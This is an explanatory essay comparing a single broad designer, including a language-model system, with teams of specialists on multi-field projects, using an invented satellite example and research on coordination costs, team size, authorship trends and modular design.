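# One mind or a team of specialists: integrating many fields in complex projects

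## The choice between one mind and a team

Many projects need more fields of knowledge than one person can master. Usually a different person handles each specialty, meaning a field that takes years to master, and the team combines the results afterwards. In Kellogg Insight's *The Science Behind the Growing Importance of Collaboration* (2017), the economist Benjamin Jones points out that two brothers designed and flew an aeroplane in 1903, while a Boeing 787 has dozens of specialists working on its engines alone. Specialists have to explain their work to each other, wait for answers and redo work when the parts do not fit. Coordination cost is the general term for such time, effort and errors, which arise only because several people divide the work.

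Until recently, a single worker with command of all the needed fields was mostly hypothetical. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, have made the comparison practical because a single model has some command of nearly every specialty. If coordination is a large burden on a team, a system that avoids it could be much more powerful than its skill in any one field suggests. Breadth is worth less if that burden is small or if the system has a similar one in another form. The value of breadth therefore depends on what the burden consists of, and a worked example makes its parts easier to distinguish.

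### An invented satellite

This example is invented, though some of its numbers come from real hardware. A group is building a small satellite that photographs coastlines and sends the pictures down by radio. The project needs six specialties: structure, heat control, optics, power, radio and software. Real projects divide the work in much the same way. NASA's *State-of-the-Art of Small Spacecraft Technology* (2026), a yearly survey of available hardware, has separate chapters for power, structures, thermal control, avionics (the onboard electronics) and communications, and each chapter stands alone.

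Six specialties make fifteen possible pairs. In this satellite seven of the pairs are dependencies, meaning that a change to one part may require a change to the other:

- **Structure–heat:** the metal frame carries heat from the electronics to the outer panels.
- **Heat–optics:** lenses shift and lose focus as their temperature changes.
- **Optics–structure:** the frame holds the lenses in line.
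- **Power–radio:** the radio draws more electricity than anything else on board while it transmits.
- **Radio–software:** the software has to feed pictures to the radio as fast as the radio can send them.
- **Software–power:** the software switches units on and off to stay within what the battery can supply.
- **Power–heat:** nearly every watt that the power system delivers turns into heat inside the body.

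The radio's heat counts as part of the link between power and heat, because the heat engineer gets it from the power engineer's table of how much power each unit draws. Structure, heat and optics therefore form one tightly linked group, and power, radio and software form another, with a single link between the two groups. An interface exists wherever parts made by different people have to fit together, and it includes the assumptions each side makes about the other.

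### A stronger radio, with six specialists

The customer now asks for twice as many pictures a day, and the radio engineer proposes doubling the transmitter's output. Microwave Journal's *Thermal Power Handling and Testing of RF PCBs for Deep Space Communication* describes a real small satellite from the University of Colorado whose amplifier turns only about a quarter of its electricity into radio waves, so 7.5 of every 10 watts become heat. At the same efficiency, doubling the invented satellite's radio output from 2.5 to 5 watts raises the power it draws from 10 to 20 watts and the heat it sheds from 7.5 to 15.

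The radio engineer passes the proposal to the power engineer in a handoff, a transfer of unfinished work from one person to another. The power engineer has to find 10 more watts for every transmission, would like more solar cells, and asks the software engineer to keep the camera off while the radio is on. The software engineer also has to supply data at twice the old rate. Meanwhile, the heat engineer sees 7.5 more watts in the power table.

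Those watts are hard to get rid of because space has no air to carry heat away. The heat has to travel through solid parts to the outer surface and radiate from there. Small satellites have little surface, and NASA notes in its thermal chapter that solar cells, radiators and instrument openings all compete for it. The power engineer and the heat engineer therefore need the same panel, one for new cells and the other for a new radiator. The path from the amplifier to the frame also matters. Microwave Journal reports that a better heat-conducting pad brought the Colorado circuit board down from over 120°C to 77°C, below its limit of 85°C.

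So the heat engineer asks for a thicker metal bracket under the radio. The structure engineer provides one, and it carries more heat into the panel that holds the camera. The panel expands, the lenses warm and move, and the optics engineer reports that the pictures will blur. To prevent this, the optics engineer proposes shorter transmissions, which would sacrifice part of the original gain. The problem is now back with the radio engineer, and the change has crossed all seven dependencies.

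Suppose each engineer needs a day for the calculation and each handoff adds a day of waiting. The longest route runs from radio through power, heat and structure to optics. That is five days of work and four of waiting, so nine working days pass before anyone learns about the blur.

The change need not have spread this far. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, a set of case studies at an aerospace and an automotive company, found that changes tend to spread when coupled parts have too little margin between them. If the radiator could have shed another 8 watts, the heat engineer could have absorbed the extra load. Engineers call a part a module if it can change with little effect on anything else, and the radio in this satellite is not a module.

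When changes do spread, the problems they cause often appear late. *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* covers 41,500 change requests from eight years of design work on a complex sensor system with 46 subsystem areas. Change activity peaked late in the programme, driven by rework that engineers found they needed when they put the parts together and tested them. A lone designer would also have faced some of that rework, since some faults appear only in testing.

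### The same change in one mind

If one designer who knew all six fields as well as the specialists do handled the whole satellite, the physics would be the same. The new radio would still shed 15 watts, the panel would still expand, and the designer would still have six calculations to do.

A designer who works across the fields can see earlier where a proposal leads. Doubling the transmitter's output would let the spacecraft send more pictures, and so would a larger antenna. NASA explains in its communications chapter that a larger antenna lets designers raise the data rate or cut the transmitting power, though higher-gain antennas need more accurate pointing. The radio specialist knows this but has no particular reason to prefer the antenna. A designer who is also thinking about the camera's focus does, and may reject the stronger amplifier before doing any calculations.

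The result is closer on elapsed time. The single designer takes six days to do six calculations in a row. The software engineer works alongside the others, so the team takes 5 + 4*w* days, where *w* is the wait in days at each handoff. The single designer finishes sooner only if *w* is longer than a quarter of a day. This is a toy calculation, but it suggests that the value of one mind depends heavily on how badly the team is organised.

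### Four costs of dividing the work

The radio story mixes together four costs: translation between specialist vocabularies, loss of project state, waiting for others, and conflicting aims.

Translation goes wrong easily even with a word as plain as "watt". A "five-watt radio" is a radio that sends out 5 watts. The power engineer has to supply 20 and the heat engineer has to remove 15, and anyone who takes the label for the heat load will build a radiator a third of the necessary size. Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, distinguishes syntactic, semantic and pragmatic boundaries between specialists, each harder to cross than the one before. *Knowledge boundaries and transactive memory system development in cross functional teams* glosses them as differences in vocabulary, in interpretation and in interests. Translation deals with vocabulary and interpretation,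 and a glossary only helps with vocabulary. Dougherty (1992), in *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms*, found that departments had their own "thought worlds", which kept innovators from combining what they knew. A mind that has mastered all six fields plainly removes this cost, at least inside the project. (It still has to explain itself to the customer.)

Project state is what the people on a particular project have decided, tried, finished and left open at a given moment. Suppose the optics engineer tried the camera on the opposite wall in March and gave up because of stray sunlight. In August the structure engineer, who never heard about it, proposes the opposite wall to fix the blur. The structure engineer could know more about optics and still not know what happened in March. A shared database helps with part of this, but a table of current values usually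 leaves out why people rejected the alternatives. One mind can't lose this information between colleagues, but it does have to remember it, and long projects produce more than most minds can remember.

The best evidence on waiting comes from Team-X, a group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that produces early designs for space missions. Chachere, Kunz and Levitt (2009), in *The Role of Reduced Latency in Integrated Concurrent Engineering*, report that Team-X takes about three weeks to produce designs that used to take nine months. They attribute this mainly to short response latency, the lag between asking a question and getting an answer good enough to continue with. They illustrate the effect with a task made of 100 one-day pieces of work and 100 one-day waits for information, which takes 40 working weeks. Automating the work so that each piece takes a minute, or cutting each wait to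 a minute, would still leave a task of about 20 weeks. Doing both would reduce it to about three hours.

The 40-week task is a calculation, not a measurement, but it matters for any claim about AI because a very fast system that has to ask people questions and wait a day for each answer only halves the schedule. Team-X also complicates the case for a single mind, because it almost eliminated waiting without anyone mastering all the fields. About eighteen domain experts sit in one room for three three-hour sessions, with networked workstations and a shared database of nearly four thousand design variables. Chachere and colleagues add that other groups trying to compress their schedules in this way have consistently failed, so the method is evidently hard to copy. A single mind would still have to wait for suppliers, test equipment and the customer.

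Conflicting aims remain even when specialists understand each other. Austin-Breneman, Yu and Yang (2014), in *Biased Information Passing Between Subsystems Over Time in Complex System Design*, interviewed twelve practitioners at a large aerospace organisation. Subsystem designers routinely gave each other worst-case figures to keep some margin for themselves, and most of them independently used the phrase "keeping something in my back pocket". One engineer described mass estimates with a cushion that started at 30% and shrank to 10% near the final design review.

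In the satellite, a radio engineer who needs 20 watts and pads the figure by 30% asks for 26. If the power engineer adds another 30%, the table shows nearly 34, and the heat engineer prepares for about 25 watts of heat instead of 15. Austin-Breneman and colleagues simulated a simpler case, in which the designers of two subsystems took turns optimising their own designs and padded the numbers they passed on. The padding added to the rounds needed to settle on a design and made the final design worse. Spare capacity does make a system robust and can stop a change from spreading, but when each engineer hides it, nobody knows how much there is.

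Solar cells and radiators still compete for space on the same panel when one mind designs both. The integrator, the person or system responsible for making the parts work as a whole, has to settle that conflict. A single designer is automatically the integrator and has no departmental budget to defend, which removes one motive for padding. The same may not be true of every AI system, particularly one made of several agents with separate instructions.

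Broad knowledge alone solves the problem of translation between fields. Lost project state depends on memory, waiting depends on speed, and conflicting aims depend on goals, so a system could know every field and still do badly on all three.

### What a team gives in return

Teams also have advantages, and the most obvious is parallel work. If each of the satellite's six parts needs thirty days of design that does not depend on the others, six people can finish in thirty days, while one person needs 180. One person working at human speed could not plausibly save enough time on handoffs to make up the difference.

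Real figures from Team-X allow a rougher check. A typical project takes fewer than 500 person-hours spread over four weeks. One person working 40 hours a week would need up to twelve and a half weeks for the same hours. Chachere and colleagues observe that coordination and rework in this way of working take at least as much effort as the direct work. If they took exactly half of the 500 hours and a polymath could skip all of it, the remaining 250 hours would still take just over six weeks, about two weeks longer than the team needs. A machine that works several times faster than a person would finish before the team.

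Depth is harder to assess. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, model the trade-off between depth and coordination by writing net output per team member as

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*),

where *n* is the number of specialists, *H* is the general knowledge available, *B* is the benefit and *C* is the coordination cost per member. *B* rises with *n* because people who concentrate on fewer tasks get better at them; a surgeon who operates all the time is better than a doctor who operates occasionally. *C* rises with *n* too. The best team size is the one at which another specialist would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

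Becker and Murphy also consider what happens if *B* does not depend on *n*: a team of one is then best as long as *C* rises. This is roughly the formal version of the argument for a single broad AI system. If the system is already as good in each field as a specialist could become, splitting up the fields only adds coordination costs. The argument depends mostly on that condition, and the model leaves out deadlines, so it misses the advantage of parallel work. People already choose breadth where it is cheap enough. Becker and Murphy point to economists who also train as lawyers, and observe that joint degrees are less common in health economics, where the second degree would be in medicine and cost far more.

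A team also provides independent checks. Suppose the single designer wrongly believes that the amplifier is 50% efficient. The power budget, the radiator and the focus calculation will all rest on that figure and be consistent with each other. In a team, a power engineer who has tested such amplifiers may object. Chachere and colleagues cite observations of Team-X members overhearing a mistake in someone else's conversation and correcting it, but a rough simulation of how much this helps was inconclusive.

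### Language models as the one mind

A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, learned numbers that are identical in every copy of the model. This knowledge would let one system handle questions about both radiators and lens mounts. The state of a particular project is not in the weights. It has to fit in the context window, the limited text a model can process at once, and each running copy has its own window. A copy could therefore have detailed general information about stray sunlight but no record that somebody rejected the opposite wall in March.

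An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, using tools and reading the results. A single-agent system gives all the work to one agent with one running record, and is the nearest equivalent of the designer who knows all six fields. But once the satellite's drawings, test results and correspondence no longer fit in the context window, the agent has to work from notes and summaries, which is much like a handoff to its own later steps. A multi-agent system has several agents that must exchange messages or share files. Six copies of one agent could design the six parts in parallel and would use "watt" in the same sense, but the copy working on the structure would learn about March only if the optics copy had written it down.

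## Estimating how many people it takes to hold the knowledge

The hypothetical satellite needed six engineers because each had mastered one field. If each had mastered two, three engineers could have covered it. More generally, the size of the smallest team that can cover a project is the number of fields the project requires divided by the number each person has mastered. Benjamin Jones, the economist who compared the Wright brothers with the Boeing 787, has built a theory of innovation around how the breadth of one person's knowledge changes as total knowledge grows.

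### Deeper knowledge, narrower people

Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the observation that knowledge is hard to hand down. Children can't inherit chemistry the way they can inherit a factory. They have to learn it from the beginning, at a limited speed and within one lifetime. If the field has grown, they can study for longer or learn a smaller part of it.

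Jones places all knowledge on a circle, with electronics on one stretch and biochemistry on another. The depth *D* is how much an inventor must learn at each point to reach the frontier. Each inventor picks a starting point and a breadth *b*, the stretch of the circle to master, and must learn *b* × *D*. Ideas then arrive at random, and each requires expertise over a stretch of length *k*. Carrying out an idea takes *k*/*b* people, rounded up, so an inventor whose breadth is at least *k* can do it alone.

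Suppose an inventor masters a tenth of the circle of knowledge and has an idea that spans three tenths of it. The idea needs a team of three. A generation later, the depth of knowledge has doubled, and new inventors respond by learning 50% more. Each of them covers only 0.075 of the circle, so the same idea now needs a team of four.

Whether breadth really shrinks depends on how much extra study people choose. In the model, spending on education keeps a constant ratio to lifetime income, so it grows at the same rate as the economy's productivity, *g*. The result is

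growth rate of *b* = (1/*ε* − *δ*) × *g*,

where *δ* is the percentage by which depth rises when productivity rises by 1%, and *ε* is the percentage by which the cost of education rises when someone learns 1% more. People become narrower if *δ* is greater than 1/*ε*, which means that knowledge deepens faster than the extra study can absorb. This isn't inevitable. A scientific revolution that simplified a field could make *D* fall.

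Jones illustrates the *k*/*b* problem with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. According to one historian, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, and the project lagged without him.

One assumption matters a great deal here: forming a team costs nothing in the model, and the right teammates are always available. The model therefore gives a headcount, and the waiting, mistranslation and padding of the satellite story would all come on top. (Narrowness still has a price in the model, because broader people have more to build on and so add more to productivity.)

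Jones derives six predictions. Three are about change over time. Education lengthens, and if depth grows fast enough, people also specialise more and work in larger teams. The other three compare fields at a single moment. Deeper fields should have more specialised people and larger teams, but the same amount of education as shallow ones. Education should be equal because newcomers enter any field that pays unusually well until incomes even out, and people with equal incomes choose the same amount of education. In a deep field, the same education covers a narrower range of knowledge.

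### Tests on inventors

To test this, Jones used records of 2.9 million US patents granted between 1963 and 1999. The records include inventors' names from 1975 onwards, and Jones got birth dates for about 56,000 of these inventors from a public website.

| Measure | Trend per decade | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | up about 0.6 years | very small: about 29 in 30 of 36 categories |
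| Chance that a solo inventor changes field between patents | down about 6% | large, but some categories are simply broader than others |
| Inventors per patent | up about 17% | large: 1.41 for amusement devices, 2.90 for drugs |

Average team size rose from 1.70 in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the period, and it rose in all 36 categories. Jones estimated depth by counting the tree of earlier patents behind each patent, meaning the ones it cites, the ones those cite, and so on. Patents with bigger trees had bigger teams. Among the deepest patents, one standard deviation more depth was associated with about one extra inventor. Bigger teams cited slightly less, so the pattern can't be explained by big teams citing more freely.

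The measures are rough. The inventors with known ages make up about 7.5% of US inventors, and each had at least one patent not yet signed over to an employer. The specialisation measure covers only people who patent alone, because an inventor on a team can change field by relying on a colleague. Still, the trends together are more convincing than any one of them. Longer education alone proves little, since the model predicts it even if the frontier of knowledge is fixed. But with a fixed frontier, the extra years of education should have made inventors broader, and inventors seem to have become narrower.

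### Bigger teams and costlier progress

Scientific papers show the same growth in teams on a larger scale. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) covered 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Teams also came to produce most of the most cited work. Jones told Kellogg Insight that in the 1950s and 1960s, solo authors in many fields were more likely than teams to produce a very highly cited paper, but that teams are now more likely to do so in every field. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, partly because more authors have more colleagues who might cite them. However, that effect would more easily explain a constant advantage for teams than a shift in advantage from solo authors to teams.

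If each person knows a smaller share of what matters, the same amount of progress should take more people. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) found that it does in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (this is Charles Jones, a different economist). Doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

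The burden of knowledge is only one possible explanation for this. Another is that people have already found the easy ideas. Jones points out that patents per US research worker fell by about half after 1975, and thinks teams grew roughly enough to account for it. But going from 1.70 to 2.25 inventors per patent cuts patents per inventor by only 24%, so a good part of the fall must come from something else.

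Larger teams may also do a different kind of work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) scored more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects on a disruption index. For a given paper, the index counts the later papers that cite it but none of its references, subtracts the number that cite both it and its references, and divides the result by the number that cite either. A high score suggests that the paper replaced what came before. Small teams' work scored higher, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

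Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) have since challenged the index. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, they argue that lengthening reference lists push scores towards zero whether or not science has changed, which undermines comparisons with anything else that changes over time, including team size. The finding about small teams is therefore suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to assume that the number of people who can hold the knowledge is also the number who will use it most originally.

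### Equipment, money and custom

Teams can grow without their members becoming more specialized. A particle detector takes hundreds of people to build and run. Funders may favour consortia, and some laboratories list the director and every technician as authors.

Mathematics needs hardly any equipment, so it is a useful check on whether equipment explains the growth of teamwork. Wuchty and colleagues found that the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. Furniture, one of the 36 categories in Jones's patents, is a similar check, and its teams grew too. Courtesy authorship is also less likely to inflate patent teams, since US law reserves inventorship for people who helped to conceive the invention. The trend held in corporate, government and other settings, so it is hard to attribute to one kind of funder.

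The fall in field-switching among solo inventors is probably the best evidence for distinguishing between explanations of team growth. Costly equipment and generous author lists would both make teams larger, but neither gives someone who works alone a reason to stay in one field. Jones (2026) presents more recent supporting evidence in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. He describes the "pivot penalty": the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact the new work has. The penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s, for both patents and papers.

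None of this shows how much of the growth in teams comes from people having narrower knowledge. In experimental physics, the share could be small. The average author count is therefore a poor guide to how many specialties a planned project needs.

### A burden that someone pays once

Jones's model depends on the fact that each person has to learn separately. If ten thousand engineers each need six fields, society has to pay for sixty thousand educations, and the next generation has to learn it all again. A developer can train a language model once and copy the weights. Deeper knowledge may make the next training run more expensive, but the developer can spread that cost across every copy, and nobody's career gets shorter. If *b* covered the whole circle, *k*/*b* would never exceed one, and a single system could hold the knowledge for any project.

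However, *b* counts only knowledge that reaches the frontier, so a model with a good graduate's grasp of every subject but no frontier expertise would have a *b* of zero. The model would also lack any knowledge that specialists have never written down.

The evidence on breadth is strong for ordinary professional work. OpenAI's GDPval test (2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and mechanical engineering, and has experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that one model, GPT-5.2, had matched or beaten the experts in about 71% of comparisons. These tasks are self-contained and mostly well short of a research frontier. The clearest case at the frontier is mathematics. Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* cites a language-model system that produced a formal proof resolving one of Paul Erdős's open problems in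 January 2026, and a public ledger of dozens of other problems that AI has fully resolved.

In the 2026 talk, Jones applies the burden of knowledge to AI directly. Human researchers search for ideas close to what they already know, while a model that has read everything can combine ingredients from distant fields. That makes Jones optimistic about AI's creativity, but much less so about the speed of research as a whole, because a project also needs experiments and other steps that broad knowledge doesn't replace. Work with a former postdoc, Mohammad Ahmadpoor, suggests to Jones that research tasks combine like a harmonic average, in which the weakest parts count most. If AI did half the tasks instantly and the other half stayed as they were, overall productivity would be

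1 / (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 2,

or only double. The Team-X calculation had the same shape, with waits in place of experiments.

Small error rates also add up across fields. Jones says that 98% is an excellent score on a test but not good enough for a rocket. In a project with six fields, a 98% chance of getting each one right gives an 89% chance of getting all six right, if the mistakes are independent. Jones also observed in April 2026 that the most successful AI discovery tools had been specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The results in mathematics suggest that this is changing, at least where a computer can check the answer.

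Other economists differ on what remains for people to do. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model AI as a better way to search through combinations and treat human judgement as indispensable, particularly where data are sparse. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model AI as lightening the burden by condensing what people need to read, but also filtering out material that would have been useful later. They find that AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, and can slow it in between.

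### Scientific teams since 2022

If teams exist because each person's knowledge is narrow, and language models have broad knowledge, more scientists should now be working alone. Single-author papers have recently become more common on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or alongside journal publication. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) reports that their share of submissions fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 11.1% a year earlier. The share rose in all eight of the site's subject areas. Alsudais does not test whether AI caused the increase.

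*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) compared 26 fields in a much larger database. After 2022, the decline of solo authorship slowed or reversed in 23 of them. Chemistry and physics were essentially flat, as one would expect if their teams exist to run equipment. But that contrast may partly reflect timing, because physics papers on arXiv shifted towards single authors in early 2026, by about two percentage points in a year.

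It is less clear that the new solo authors are using AI for knowledge they lack. Matsui found that their papers stayed about as close to their earlier joint work as those of people who kept collaborating, and that their output covered a 23% narrower range of topics. They also leaned towards computational work. Researchers who had gained new specialties through AI would presumably branch out more. The pattern looks more like researchers using AI for coding, data handling and statistics within a field they already know. Matsui could not rule out that some of it is low-quality mass production.

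Some co-authors may also have been included largely to help with the English. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports that author teams in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that covers most scientific fields, shrank between 2022 and 2025 only where the first author was not a native English speaker.

Work within teams has become more specialised. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied the statements of who did what in 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers. After 2022, most kinds of task were shared among fewer people, and each person took on a slightly narrower set. The changes are small (by 2025, about 0.08 fewer types of task per author than in 2022) and appear almost entirely in newly formed teams. Average team size fell from 6.62 in 2018–19 to 6.23 in 2024–25. So far, LLMs seem to have helped people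 do their own part with less help from others, rather than turning them into generalists.

Studies that try to identify AI users mostly find that they work in smaller teams, though the size of the difference depends on the measure. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) estimates that papers with the maximum score for AI writing have teams 21.3% smaller than papers with no sign of it. The averages in its matched sample of papers from the PLOS journals are 5.81 and 6.07 authors, a gap of about 4%. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million natural science papers and found that those using AI had 1.33 fewer authors, or 19%. Junior researchers accounted for about two thirds of that difference. Most of the AI papers used older, narrower methods, so the result is weak evidence about a system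 that spans many fields. It may also reflect the kinds of problem that suit AI.

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) found that social and behavioural scientists who wrote with AI published about 36% more solo papers in 2025 and also worked with more co-authors. Fourie's model offers a possible explanation for both. AI makes research cheaper, so a laboratory takes on more of it, but AI also does a larger share of each project. The number of people needed depends on the amount of research multiplied by the share people still do, so it can rise before it falls.

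Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 2025 and found no detectable effect on author counts. If adoption depends only on capability, 2027 is forecast to be the last year that teams grow in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science. With realistic delays, the last year is 2028, and if adoption levels off below about 80% of the tasks that AI could do, team size never peaks. In hands-on fields, with Fourie's benchmark numbers, which include an AI that costs a tenth as much as a person per task, teams grow and never shrink again if people must still do more than about 7% of the work. A satellite that people have to assemble and test would probably require more human work than that.

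## Dividing the work where its parts depend on each other least

When a project needs several specialists, someone has to decide who will work closely together and who will talk only occasionally. The usual advice is to divide the work so that each group depends little on the others. Some of the reasons for this advice apply to any designer, but others come from the limits of human memory and attention and might not apply to a much broader mind.

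### Watches and rooms

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the advantage of modules with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch as a single unit, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever Tempus puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger unit, and combines ten of the larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, Hora loses only the work on the current unit.

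Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.004%, of finishing a watch without interruption. Hora has a 0.99¹⁰ chance, or about 90%, of finishing a unit without interruption, and needs 111 units of all sizes per watch. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact figure is nearer 2,000 (about 2.3 million attempts to add a part, compared with 1,170), which is still enough to put Tempus out of business.

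Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong within its parts and weak but not negligible between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the whole building takes days. Once the rooms have evened out, one thermometer in each is enough to measure its temperature. The parts of such a system behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run they affect each other only through totals or averages. In the satellite, for example, the heat engineer needs to know how many watts the power system delivers, but not the layout of its circuits.

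Nearly decomposable systems are also easier to understand. Simon suggests that working out the behaviour of a complex system without this structure could take more memory and computation than people have. It's therefore unclear how far the world is nearly decomposable, and how far people just fail to notice the parts that aren't.

### Hidden decisions

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program among programmers. The program takes lines of text, makes every version of each line that can be produced by moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

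The conventional division follows the steps of the process. One programmer writes the part that reads the lines, another writes the part that rotates them, and so on. All the parts work directly on the same tables in memory, so changing how the program stores a line means changing every part.

Parnas's alternative makes one module responsible for storage. The other modules get text only through requests such as "the third character of the second word in line nine", so their programmers don't need to know the storage format, and changing the format means changing only the storage module. This is *information hiding*, in which each module contains a design decision that people working on the other modules don't need to know. People can also start sooner, because agreeing on a few kinds of request is quicker than designing tables that suit everyone.

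Hiding everything that should be hidden is difficult, even in a program this small. Parnas admits that he specified a fixed order for the rotated lines, though the other modules didn't need one and it ruled out some useful later changes.

### Conway's law

The organisation often exists before the design does. Conway (1968) argues in *How Do Committees Invent?* that the design will then have the same structure as the organisation.

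The argument starts with a diagram of the finished system, in which each subsystem is a point and a line joins any two subsystems that have to work together. If a line joins two subsystems, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on an interface. If no line joins them, the groups had no interface to agree on. A diagram of which groups communicated will therefore have the same lines as the system's diagram, except that subsystems designed by the same group merge into a single point.

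So an organisation can't effectively pursue a design that needs lines of communication it doesn't have. In Conway's words, no design group is "both organized and unbiased". In one example, a research company had eight people to write two compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run. It assigned five people to the first compiler, which ran in five phases, and three to the second, which ran in three.

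Conway concedes in a note that his argument may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. The argument also covers only the connections that designers intended. The satellite's radio warms the camera even if the radio and optics engineers have never spoken. Conway later recalled that the name "Conway's law" came from Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, and that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because it didn't prove its thesis. That objection was fair, since a few anecdotes about compilers don't establish a law.

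### Drawing the dependencies

Engineers often record dependencies in a table called a design structure matrix. In the version that Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, describe, every task has a row and a column, and an X means that the task in that row depends on the task in that column. The satellite's seven dependencies run in both directions, so each one appears twice:

| | Structure | Heat | Optics | Power | Radio | Software |
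|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | • | X | X | | | |
| **Heat** | X | • | X | X | | |
| **Optics** | X | X | • | | | |
| **Power** | | X | | • | X | X |
| **Radio** | | | | X | • | X |
| **Software** | | | | X | X | • |

A good row order makes the groups visible without changing the satellite. Here the Xs fill two blocks, at the top left and bottom right, and only the link between power and heat lies outside them. If structure, heat and optics form one team and power, radio and software form another, one of the seven dependencies crosses between the teams.

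If the company puts structure, power and software together because those three engineers already share an office, five dependencies cross the boundary between the teams: structure–heat, structure–optics, power–radio, power–heat and software–radio. Six specialties can be divided into two teams of three in ten ways, and all but the best leave four or five dependencies crossing.

In the example of the stronger radio, news of the change passed from radio to power, heat, structure and optics. Only one of those four handoffs crosses between teams with the good grouping, while all four do with the bad one. If a handoff takes a day between teams but an hour within one, the specialists discover the blurred pictures after about 6.4 working days with the good grouping and nine with the bad one. The lone designer needed six days, one for each calculation, whereas the specialists need only five days of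 calculation because their software engineer works at the same time as the others. In this example, good boundaries can therefore recover most of the time that a lone designer would save.

The count gives a weak dependency the same weight as a strong one and leaves out dependencies that nobody knows about.

### How well organisations match their products

Colfer and Baldwin draw a second matrix for the people, with a mark wherever two of them have a tie that helps them coordinate, such as regular communication, a shared location or a shared employer. The *mirroring hypothesis* predicts that the marks in the two matrices fall in the same cells. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies relevant to the hypothesis, 50 of which described industries and firms, including firms' relations with suppliers and partners. Of these 50, 70% found strong evidence of mirroring, 22% found partial mirroring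 and 8% found none.

But 10 of the 18 descriptive studies of open collaborative projects (56%) didn't support the hypothesis. Most of these projects produce software that anyone can read and modify. Contributors can inspect the current code, change it, see what happens and undo the change if it does damage, so they can learn from the code much of what they would otherwise have to ask a colleague. Colfer and Baldwin compare this to the way social insects coordinate. Coordinating through the code works best for small contributions to parts that are easy to understand. The more interdependent parts still tend to have a core group whose members talk to each other a lot.

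A correlation between the structures of teams and products doesn't show whether managers arranged the teams to suit the product or the product took its shape from the teams. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, looked for the second effect by comparing pairs of software products that do the same job. In each pair, one product came from a commercial firm with a full-time team in one place, and the other came from a scattered open-source community with no formal authority. The open-source product was more modular in every pair. The paired products differed by up to a factor of eight in how far a change to one component could spread to others.

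The comparison is suggestive, but open-source projects may need modular code to survive. Colfer and Baldwin describe how outside programmers rejected the Mozilla web browser's code because it was too complex, and a team at Netscape then redesigned it to be more modular. If volunteers abandon tangled projects, the surviving ones will be modular whether or not Conway's law holds. The Netscape team is also a counterexample to the strict form of the law, because it was close-knit yet deliberately produced a modular design.

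In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004) examined a large aircraft engine one interface at a time. For each pair of components, they asked whether one depended on the other to work properly, and whether its design team had requested technical information directly from the other's. In the low-pressure turbine, for example, vibration can pass from the vanes to the blades, so the teams designing them would be expected to talk. A known interface with no such request is an *unmatched interface*.

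MacCormack and colleagues summarise the result as a strong tendency for communication to follow the key interfaces, with mismatches more likely where a dependency crossed an organisational or system boundary. A matrix can help planners draw boundaries that leave few dependencies between teams, but people are more likely to neglect the ones that remain. Some mismatches in the engine project were harmless or even useful. Two teams that talk despite having no known interface may be dealing with an undocumented dependency. Other mismatches, according to Sosa and colleagues, can lead to major rework and affect customers.

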